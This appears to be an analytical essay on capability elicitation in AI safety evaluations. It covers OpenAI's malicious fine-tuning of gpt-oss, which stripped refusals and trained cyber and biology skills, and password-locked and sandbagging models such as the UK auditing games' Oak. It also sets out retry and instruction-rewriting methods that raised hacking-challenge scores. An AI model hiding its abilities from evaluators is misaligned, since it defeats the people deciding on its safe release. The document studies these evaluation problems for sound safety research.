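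The conflict is less serious when the verdict is "cannot". Rerunning only the failed attempts can raise the score but not lower it. Overfitting would also raise the score, so it can't explain a repaired score that is still clearly below the threshold. The evaluator can publish the scores from before and after the repairs, with a log of each change.

The sealed test becomes important when the repairs raise the model's score above the threshold. The evaluator then needs to know whether the repairs made the agent better in general or only fixed those particular attempts. The cleanest way to find out is to run the repaired agent on tasks that nobody has used yet, which is a good reason to hold some back from the start.

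## The view that the run need only match an assumed attacker

METR's sorting of failures and the institutes' record-keeping both leave open how much effort an evaluation should represent. Some evaluators decide this by asking who might misuse the model. In their view, the run only has to get as far as those attackers would, even if that falls short of the model's limit. If evaluators with at least as much skill and funding can't make the model dangerous, the attackers probably can't either.

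The stopping point then depends on the threat. Someone worried about a lone criminal with one rented GPU (the type of chip developers use to train AI models) can stop much sooner than someone worried about an intelligence agency.

### Comparing the evaluator with the attacker

Joshua Clymer sets out this reasoning in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* and calls it human-bounding elicitation. A red team of people plays the part of the real attackers, and the evaluation is sound if the team is more capable than they are. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Judging the evaluation then mostly means comparing the two groups' labour and skills.

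A model might behave more dangerously in use than in the test, for instance because it deliberately underperformed for the evaluators. Clymer treats this possibility as a separate problem. Having a red team that is better than the attackers doesn't rule it out.

Matching the attacker isn't enough if luck affects the result. Suppose an evaluator and an equally skilled attacker each miss 70% of capable models. Out of 100 capable models, the evaluator would wrongly clear 70. If the attacker's choices are independent of the evaluator's, the attacker would succeed with 21 of those 70. With five such attackers, at least one would succeed with about 58 of them. The real numbers would be lower, because people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the evaluator needs a clear lead over the attackers, as in Clymer's example, and has to consider all of them together.

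Clymer doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community, whose methods keep improving. If a model runs only on its developer's secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond to what it finds. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat the evaluation, but it can't recall the copies. The run for an open-weight model therefore has to match future attackers as well as today's.

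### What $36 can buy

Attackers may not need much money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary attacker eight hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, for less than $36. The attacker had to improve an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, without help from a stronger model or any outside knowledge. The test used challenges from a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition for high school students, where players find hidden text by breaking into a system or decoding a file.

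The original agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges on a single attempt. Within the budget, the score rose to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own task instructions after each failure and try again. Part of that gain came from having more attempts, but rewriting the instructions worked better than the same number of plain retries.

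This method works only if the attacker can restart from the same point, as they can when analysing a program on their own computer. They can't do this on a website that locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on just 33 of its own successful transcripts. After five passes through this data, it beat the original model on the test challenges at every number of attempts they allowed. After ten passes, it did better on first attempts at the development challenges, but its answers were less varied and it gained less from retrying. An evaluator choosing between those two checkpoints would need to know how many attempts the attacker gets.

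The same team recommends that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. This is a useful addition to the attacker view, because an evaluator with a larger budget may still miss something a poorer attacker would try. A team could spend a million dollars on reinforcement learning and never test rewriting the instructions, which is much cheaper.

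### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI applied the attacker view to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. To estimate the worst case, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model as a hostile actor might, which they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

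Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has good RL infrastructure, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. At the price Wei and colleagues paid, $1 million buys about 220,000 H100-hours. That is roughly a tenth of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues don't state what their own runs cost.

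OpenAI had some clear advantages over this attacker. It used its most effective internal RL methods and could draw on stronger unreleased models and private datasets. An attacker's main advantage is that they can keep working on the released weights for years.

Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals with a stage of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. After they tuned the settings slightly, the model refused almost none of these requests and did as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained separate versions for cybersecurity and biology.

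### The cybersecurity run

The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at high school and college level, plus some with no stated level. The model worked in a sandbox with a command line and common hacking tools. It could also browse the web, so the team blocked sites that contained solutions and pages that mentioned a challenge's name or its hidden text. They saw no cheating through the browser.

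To decide when to stop training, OpenAI used Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges, minus a few that overlapped with its other sets. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and estimated the solve rate from 16 attempts at each challenge.

Training seemed to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the confidence intervals. The trained model scored three percentage points below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be well below High in cybersecurity.

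Wallace and colleagues also tried three other methods:

- SFT on successful transcripts from a precursor to o3, once in the original words and once after gpt-oss had reworded them.
- A scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best.
- More attempts at each challenge.

They report that none of these added more than four points. The list doesn't include having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, the method Wei and colleagues found most effective.

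The result for repeated attempts needs a qualification, because it depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that retrying helps less. With p at 5%, for example, reaching 75% takes about 27 attempts if α is 1 but about 730 if α is 0.5.

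From the real scores, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They accept that a well-resourced attacker could make that many while searching open-source code for weaknesses, but think needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The assumed attacker has at least a million dollars to spend and could easily afford hundreds of attempts, so the negative result is much stronger for attacks on live systems than for work the attacker can do offline.

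### Zero on every cyber range

OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Every model scored zero without hints, including o3 and every version of gpt-oss. (The sources differ on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues imply that they did, while the model card reports that no model solved any range even with hints.)

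A test on which every model scores zero can't rank the models or show whether training helped. Even if training had greatly improved gpt-oss, to the point where it could nearly complete the tasks, its score would still have been zero. OpenAI could have learned more by giving partial credit for each completed step.

The zeros do provide some evidence of the models' absolute level. Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five ranges, and they treat poor performance as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. That seems reasonable if the models failed for lack of skill.

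With a limited number of attempts, an agent that has a small chance of success on any one range could still fail every time. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would fail 30 attempts in a row about 21% of the time. But this is very unlikely to have happened on all five ranges.

### Larger gains in biology

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the estimated human expert score of about 20%.

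The trained gpt-oss model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It scored below o3 on most of the biology tests. The two were about a point apart on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss was ahead, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it was 1.2 points behind.

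The biology gains don't show that the same training would have found any hidden ability in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither could help much with hacking. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The biology run shows that OpenAI could remove an obvious obstacle, but it is weaker evidence that 264 challenges were enough to teach a model to hack or to bring out a hacking ability it already had.

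### Were the remaining failures real?

The cybersecurity transcripts contained many mistakes that had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, made parsing errors when using tools, gave up early and guessed, dropped promising approaches, and made too little use of the hints in the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues interpret these as limits of the model's general ability to act as an agent. Since gpt-oss had already received extensive agentic training, they weren't surprised that more training on hacking changed little.

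METR's 2024 guidelines suggest a different reading, because they class a failure as spurious if it has an easy general fix. Applying them to OpenAI's list gives something like this:

| Failure | Likely category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing errors | Spurious | Better tool handling or basic training often fixes them |
| Misjudged tool time limits | Spurious | The same note in every prompt could state the limits |
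| Early surrender and guessing | Spurious | A non-expert could notice it, and the error always goes the same way |
| Time lost on slow commands | Tradeoff | An agent told to hurry may abandon commands it needs |
| Promising approaches dropped | Probably real | It may take an expert to see that they were promising |

OpenAI can reasonably reply that these mistakes may not meet METR's test of being easy to fix. They survived both the original training and a further round of RL by one of the best-equipped teams in the world, even though giving up early loses reward and RL should therefore have discouraged it.

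That reply assumes the run was good enough to fix whatever was fixable, which is the point in dispute. A run with too few tasks or poor settings would leave the same habits in place. RL can also be a roundabout way to fix them, since a model might need many rollouts to learn a time limit that the prompt could have stated in one sentence.

The team could help settle this by counting how many attempts failed for each reason, making the easy repairs, and rerunning those challenges. Wallace and colleagues publish neither a count nor a rerun.

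Repairs that let gpt-oss solve three more challenges in every hundred would have closed the gap with o3, so the ranking of the two models is fragile, although o3 might have gained from the same repairs. The finding that gpt-oss was below High is more secure, because o3 was also well below High and a CTF score alone wouldn't have been enough to reach that level.

OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that the results were likely lower bounds, since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that their training dataset was small, with no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that their scaffolds were simple. Other researchers had already improved results with scaffolds that divide the work among several agents. An attacker with the assumed budget could try that too, so the simple scaffolds are a shortcoming even by the standard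 OpenAI chose.

### What OpenAI published about the training

The public evidence on how the training went is thin, particularly for cybersecurity:

| Evidence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curves | Test scores plotted against training steps | None for the RL run |
| Stopping rule | None stated | Early stopping on Cybench, with no scores or stopping point published |
| Search over settings | No results published | No results published |
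| Repeat runs with different random seeds | None reported | None reported |

The missing Cybench curve matters because the set had fewer than 40 challenges. Solving one more or one fewer moves the score by at least 2.5 points, so chance could easily have made progress seem to stop.

The model card's one line on settings says that the team consulted OpenAI's internal researchers about the best hyperparameters and changed them when necessary. That is reassuring, because those researchers know a lot about training OpenAI's models, but an outsider can't tell from it which settings the team tried or how much the results varied.

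A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the tasks. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models of different ability. The published confidence intervals don't include this variation, because Wallace and colleagues calculated them by resampling one trained model's attempts at each challenge. They label these 95% intervals, but the range they describe, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is a 90% interval.

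Readers have to take much of the case for a low miss rate on trust from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. None of this suggests that the run was bad. OpenAI's staff may have seen excellent curves and tried dozens of settings.

### METR's review

OpenAI reduced this problem by asking outsiders to examine its methods before the release. One was METR, which made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Seven of the 17 concerned elicitation and six concerned additional evaluations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other.

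Some of METR's advice changed the experiment. METR was concerned about a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert score. It recommended training on more similar data, and OpenAI responded by adding the protocols containing deliberate errors. This makes the model's failure to reach expert level on that skill more convincing.

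OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. It told METR that it had preregistered thresholds for biology internally, but it didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the preregistration procedure. An outsider can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but can't fully check whether it was below High.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days with data they could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

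METR also started from evidence about another model, because the preliminary results and transcripts that OpenAI first shared came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. METR later read the published paper on gpt-oss, but it doesn't mention seeing any gpt-oss transcripts in its account. Without them, METR couldn't have sorted gpt-oss's failures as its own guidelines recommend.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the assumed one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A much poorer attacker could download them and benefit from the start-up's spending. This is a serious problem for any test that assumes a fixed attacker budget, because people who work on open models can build on one another's work.

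### After gpt-oss

Other developers seem to have been slow to follow OpenAI's example. It was still the only one Casper and colleagues knew of in March 2026. In November, Tse and colleagues argued that such tests should also cover changes other than fine-tuning, such as merging models or editing their weights directly.

Outside researchers have done some of this work after release. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a joint project on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Evo 2's developers had tried to prevent misuse by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but the researchers found that fine-tuning the model and probing its internal layers could recover harmful knowledge. Such tests are valuable, but they come too late to inform the decision to release.

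The comparisons in the gpt-oss study are now dated. Two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still working on the study, and OpenAI found that even without fine-tuning they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. In software repair, the much smaller open model that Peng and colleagues trained in 2026 solved 67.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b as released, though the two were tested on slightly different sets of tasks.

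In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company was treating all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Because the best closed models are no longer below High, a developer that now found its open model to be weaker than the best closed one would have learned much less about safety than OpenAI did from the comparison with o3.

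Wallace and colleagues point out a related weakness in comparing a new model with other open models. Each release may add only a little to what is already available, but a series of them can reach a dangerous level. If every new model scores three points more than the last, ten releases add 30 points without any developer taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

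The attacker has changed too. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the skill needed to fine-tune a model is a fragile barrier, because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. Better models can also supply better training data. OpenAI used transcripts from a precursor to o3 for its SFT experiment, but someone fine-tuning gpt-oss today could collect transcripts from much stronger open models. Even if OpenAI's run fully matched an attacker in August 2025, it may not match one in December 2026, who can still download the same weights.

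## The view that the procedure must first succeed on a model known to be capable

Readers of the gpt-oss study had to trust that OpenAI's cybersecurity training was good enough to reveal an ability. A positive control replaces some of that trust with a test. Before evaluators conclude that a model lacks an ability, they run the same procedure on a model that they know has it or acquires it with training. If the procedure fails there too, its failure on the first model is very little evidence that the ability is missing. METR's comparison with agents built on the previous generation of models is a mild version of this check.

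### Models that need a password

The evaluator needs a model that fails a task it is known to be capable of. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by fine-tuning a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone with the password can measure the hidden ability. The researchers then tried to recover it by training the model without the password.

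A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on coding, maths and finding faults in code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full written one.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a lot. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, scores often stayed far below the unlocked level no matter how many examples they used. An evaluator testing the strongest model available has the same problem, since there may be no better model to provide demonstrations.

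RL recovered most of the hidden ability on code and fault-finding. It did worse on maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a tiny model that hardly ever solves such problems, because there were too few successes to reinforce. Qwen3-8B probably had the same problem under RL alone. Greenblatt and colleagues also had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, to work. In an ordinary evaluation, someone who had tried only PPO might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

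### The recovery fraction

The natural way to score a procedure on a locked model is

recovery fraction = (tuned − locked) / (unlocked − locked),

where "locked" is the score without the password, "unlocked" is the score with it, and "tuned" is the score after training, again without the password. Suppose a model scores 5% locked, 60% unlocked and 49% after tuning. The procedure has gained 44 of the 55 hidden points, so the recovery fraction is 0.8.

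The fraction is noisy because it combines three uncertain scores. If each score in the example came from 100 tasks and the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 1.03. A narrow gap makes the fraction even noisier. With only 13 hidden points, a five-point error in the tuned score changes the fraction by almost 0.4.

An evaluator can use the fraction as a correction only if the procedure recovers the same share of every model's ability, and the experiments so far suggest that it doesn't. For example, if tuning raises the model under test from 5% to 20%, dividing the 15-point gain by 0.8 would put the true ability at about 24%, but this assumes that 0.8 also holds for that model.

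### The UK auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute tried this kind of training on agentic tasks in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. The blue team misclassified four of the five before it could train the models and three afterwards, but training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on every task where a model was holding back.

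Oak is the more relevant of the two locked models. It underperformed only on a set of 78 hacking challenges that it had to solve with tools. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points. Fine-tuning on a single transcript raised it by about 35, which gives a recovery fraction of about 2.7.

A fraction above 1 means the unlocked score was not the model's limit. The demonstration may have taught Oak to use its tools better as well as unlocking what it already knew. Part of the gain may also not be real, because the team kept whichever training epoch scored highest on the evaluation itself, which a sealed test set is meant to prevent. To check whether the lock is gone, an evaluator can give the tuned model the password. If the score rises again, some of the ability was still hidden.

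The agentic result also came after the game, when everyone knew which models were locked. During the game, the blue team had 80 person-hours for training-based work and ran out of time before it could train any model on a tool-use task.

Some models that were hiding nothing improved too, by about 10 points on certain tests, which made it hard for the blue team to tell which models were holding back. This problem matters much less for a verdict of "cannot", which also covers abilities the model learns in training.

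Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on other kinds of task did not improve its hacking score. They tried reasoning and coding demonstrations, as well as training the model not to refuse harmful requests. The training and test tasks in a positive control therefore need to differ as much as they do in the real run. For example, if an evaluator trains the model under test on high school hacking challenges and tests it on professional ones, a control that uses the same type of challenge for both training and testing is too easy.

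### When fine-tuning fails the control

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models. Some of the models had an extra defence called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing when the password is absent. Le, Tan and Williams-King report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that fine-tuning was the most dependable of these methods and the only one that worked on code generation. They also tested eleven password-locked models of their own and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on each, both by fine-tuning and by directly editing the model's internal activity.

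Fine-tuning did much worse when Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, applied it to four of the Elicitation Game's Mistral models. They compared it with simply putting five worked examples in the prompt:

| Test model | Accuracy with five examples in the prompt | Accuracy after full fine-tuning (average of five runs) |
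|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 28.2% ± 17.1 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4% | 17.8% ± 4.2 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 58.4% ± 2.3 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1% | 29.4% ± 10.7 |

On the two password-locked models, fine-tuning missed at least half of an ability that a better prompt revealed. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions. Niyigaba and colleagues still reached about 52% on both models by training only a small set of components that they had linked to the underperformance.

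An evaluator who had used only the circuit-broken base model as a control would have seen 58% and trusted the procedure. But the same procedure reached 18% on another version of a Mistral model. Results also varied a lot between runs, so a single pass or failure could be luck.

### How many passes are enough?

Positive controls can do something that METR's sorting, the institutes' checklists and the attacker comparison cannot, which is to measure the miss rate. But this takes a lot of models. If a procedure succeeds on all n of the capable models that an evaluator tries, the largest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

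1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Passes, with no failures | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |

If five controls passed and the miss rate were the highest compatible with that result, a model that began with an even chance of being capable would still have a 31% chance of being capable after failing. Running twenty-nine controls is feasible when each needs only a single demonstration, but not when each is a full agentic run.

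The formula also treats the controls as a random sample of capable models, which they never are. Both locked models in the UK game, for example, came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An evaluator with money for five controls would do better to use five different base models and several kinds of lock than to repeat one kind of control.

### Why training should remove underperformance

In his post for Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer breaks the case for this kind of training into two claims. The training signal has to give a model a lower reward or a higher loss when it underperforms, and optimisation then has to remove the underperformance. Both claims depend on the model underperforming on the training tasks as well as on the test. Oak didn't underperform on the training tasks, which is probably why the reasoning and coding demonstrations had no effect.

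The quality of the training signal depends on who provides it. If human graders can't distinguish a model's best work from its second best, the model can hold back without being graded lower. A model trained on human demonstrations learns to work as well as the people who wrote them, who may be worse at the task than it is or work in a way that doesn't suit it. Clymer gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to imitate the experts could get worse. Hacking challenges avoid most of these problems because success depends only on whether the agent finds the hidden text.

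Even with a perfect training signal, optimisation may not remove all underperformance. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. Training may also miss rare underperformance. If a model underperforms on five of 1,000 training tasks, fixing all five would raise the average success rate by at most half a percentage point, so training may leave them unfixed even if they are the tasks the evaluator cares about.

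RL also can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, whether the model avoids it deliberately or doesn't think of it. Clymer suggests that a person could propose the strategy and check whether the model can carry it out.

When recovery is low, a locked model helps to separate the two claims. The evaluator can use the password to produce some unlocked attempts and run the grader on them. If they earn no more reward than the locked attempts, the problem is the reward signal. If they earn much more, the evaluator should look at the optimisation.

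Clymer expects supervised training to quickly remove underperformance caused by one simple habit, much as a few examples can stop a model from refusing. This is reassuring about hidden abilities, but it is also the reason to doubt that a locked model is a hard enough test.

### Unlocking is easier than teaching

The main objection to locked models is that a procedure can unlock a hidden skill and still be far too weak to teach a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests whether training can reveal what a suitable prompt would reveal, and that it may be a poor guide to what an attacker could add with tools or more fine-tuning.

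Le and colleagues found that unlocking a model can take very little change. They measured one quantity inside a small locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised it, accuracy hardly changed until the value was roughly 60% of the way from −28 to +68, and then accuracy jumped. Setting such values in about five layers was enough to unlock the model. To unlock such a model, fine-tuning has to push a few numbers past a threshold, which seems much easier than teaching a model to keep track of a long attack and recover from its own mistakes.

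Irrelevant training may be enough to open some locks. As a sanity check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the *weak* model's answers, which should have taught them nothing, yet scores rose slightly on two of four tasks. An evaluator should run a similar check. If irrelevant training opens the lock as well as the real procedure does, passing the control is almost no evidence that the procedure works. Locks can be made harder to open, though perhaps not much harder. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later.

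Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to put a number on the difference. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training, but the hidden one may need far less data. Their measure is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Roughly, this is how much usable information the model took from the data.

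Suppose the loss starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.2 over 1,000 examples. If it drops all at once after the tenth example, the total excess over the final loss is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If it falls steadily throughout, the average excess is 0.9 bits per example and the total is about 900. An evaluator whose control task required learning only 18 bits has little evidence that the procedure could have taught a 900-bit skill. The measure is easier to apply to short labelled answers than to long agentic transcripts.

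Researchers have not settled how much agentic skill a model has to learn from scratch. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, then gave the original and trained versions 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the original model solved 77 at least once, the RL-trained version solved 81, and a version trained by SFT on the same problems solved 73. They conclude that RL taught the agent to solve problems it could not solve before.

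I would be too quick to read that as proof of teaching.

The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Some of the five may also have been within the original model's reach, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that a higher score after SFT or RL doesn't show whether training created the ability.

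The difference in data matters more. One demonstration was enough to unlock Oak, but Raoof and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 10,000 examples per source, and it still scored zero with the worst source. A team could easily pass the first test and then choose a source like that.

### Reproducing a published gain

Defenders of positive controls can reply that evaluators could run a second, harder control. The evaluator picks a comparable model that someone else has already trained into a better agent, and tries to reproduce the gain with the evaluator's own training code, sandboxes and graders. This tests whether the pipeline can improve an agent, regardless of whether the improvement counts as teaching.

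The published gain has to be large enough to detect reliably. Zhai and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat, because they released their code and needed only 200 training problems, but their gain of four questions in 100 is too small. The RL stage that Peng and colleagues ran has a similar weakness, since it added only 3.2 points on 500 tasks.

Raoof and colleagues' result with Qwen3-8B, which rose from 5.3% to 35.7%, is a better control. If an evaluator's pipeline reached only 15%, it would have reproduced about a third of the gain, and the evaluator would know to look for a fault before testing anything else. The control would also have exposed a pipeline that relied on RL alone.

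This answers much of the objection, but copying a recipe that already works is easier than finding one. The evaluator of a new model has to choose the data and settings without knowing what will work. A fairer control would be to give the published starting model to staff who haven't seen the recipe, with the same time and budget as the real evaluation, and measure how much of the gain they achieve.

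Deciding which models are comparable is also hard. In Hahm and colleagues' comparison, Llama gained nearly five times as many points as Qwen from the same data, so validating the pipeline on Llama would not have explained Qwen's small gain.

Peng and colleagues' SFT stage relied on transcripts from larger models, which is a further mismatch when testing the strongest models. In that case, the control should also leave out the stronger teacher. Wei and colleagues' experiment is a closer match because their agent learned from its own successful transcripts.

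## The view that a failed run never sets an upper limit

The approaches so far all try to show that a run was good enough for its failure to count, but some researchers doubt that any run can be good enough. They accept that a success proves a model can do a task, but think a failure proves only that one way of bringing out the ability didn't work.

The two claims need different amounts of evidence. "The model can do it" means that at least one method gets the model over the threshold, so a single genuine success is enough. "The model cannot do it" means that no method would, and nobody can try every combination of data, settings, prompts and tools. If s(e) is the score that method e produces and e₁ is the method the evaluator tried, then

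s(e₁) ≤ max s(e),

where the maximum is over all possible methods. The evaluator has measured the left side. The decision depends on the right side, and the inequality doesn't limit how far apart they are.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has found the best method. They also point out that models learn from what they read during a task. A model might fall just short on every skill an attack requires, look harmless in every test, and then learn what it lacks during the attack.

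This matters in practice because, according to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), companies and governments base release decisions on evaluations even though some necessary tests don't exist yet and existing ones cover only a few of the possible threats. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, knows of no principled way to quantify how hard an evaluator tried. It compares the problem to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Developers search extensively for these before a release, but users still find new ones within hours or days.

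Apollo concedes in a footnote that absence of evidence is *some* evidence of absence. It can be strong evidence. If a run would miss a capability 10% of the time when the model has it, a failed run lowers a 50% probability that the model has it to about 9%. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far if they mean that no failed run could ever be strong evidence. Their claim is more defensible if they mean that evaluators rarely know how strong the evidence is, since hardly anyone has measured a miss rate.

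### METR's tests of o1

METR had access to an early version of OpenAI's o1-preview for two weeks in 2024, and to o1-preview for six days. According to the September version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the model struggled to use tools in a basic scaffold. METR then built a scaffold in which o1-preview advised other models, and that agent did about as well as the best public model at the time.

METR could not confidently set an upper bound, because a little work on the scaffold had raised the score a lot, the model reasoned well, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of those failures reflected fundamental limits, and it expected a small amount of fine-tuning to help.

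OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports that METR reached a similar conclusion about an early checkpoint of the full o1. With a tailored scaffold, the model performed about as well as people who had two hours per task, but METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were still spurious. If such an agent solved 40 out of 100 tasks, about 42 of its 60 failures would be spurious, and fixing them could put the score anywhere from 40% to 82%.

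OpenAI used custom training, scaffolding and prompting in its own tests of o1, and still described the results as a lower bound on the risk. It also rated o1 as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, which requires an upper bound. This is an example of the gap that Apollo describes.

### Scores that rose later

The sceptics can also point to low scores that didn't last:

| Test | Model | Earlier result | Later result |
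|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 71% in one attempt, 100% in several |
| InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 43 of 85 tasks, ten attempts each | 79 of 85 tasks, five attempts each |
| KernelBench | Best of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Code ran 1.05 times as fast | Code ran 1.81 times as fast |
| OpenAI's college-level hacking challenges | o1-preview | 0% | 25% |

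The first row comes from Barnett and Thiergart. Meta had published the low score, and Google's Project Naptime raised it with a new scaffold.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 95% on a set of high-school hacking challenges. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29%, but with different models and a slightly different set of tasks. The comparison in the table is fairer because it uses GPT-4o throughout. The team started with the benchmark's original agent design, then had the model reason before each action and make a plan, and gave it more tools and turns.

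GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in its original training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those were easy. Remembered answers are unlikely to explain a gain of 36 tasks, since the same model could have remembered them in the earlier test too.

KernelBench tests how well models can speed up the low-level programs that run on GPUs. The original results suggested that the models were less useful than a standard automatic compiler. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reversed that finding after about four engineer-weeks of work, with up to $35 of computing per problem compared with less than $1 in the original study. METR also removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 harder ones, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But many of the removed tasks were unrealistically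 easy to speed up or easy to cheat on, so the change in tasks probably didn't create the gain.

Training improved performance further, even after that much work on the scaffold. METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions from all its agents and tested it on the 14 new tasks. This closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer and stronger model. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 14 tasks.

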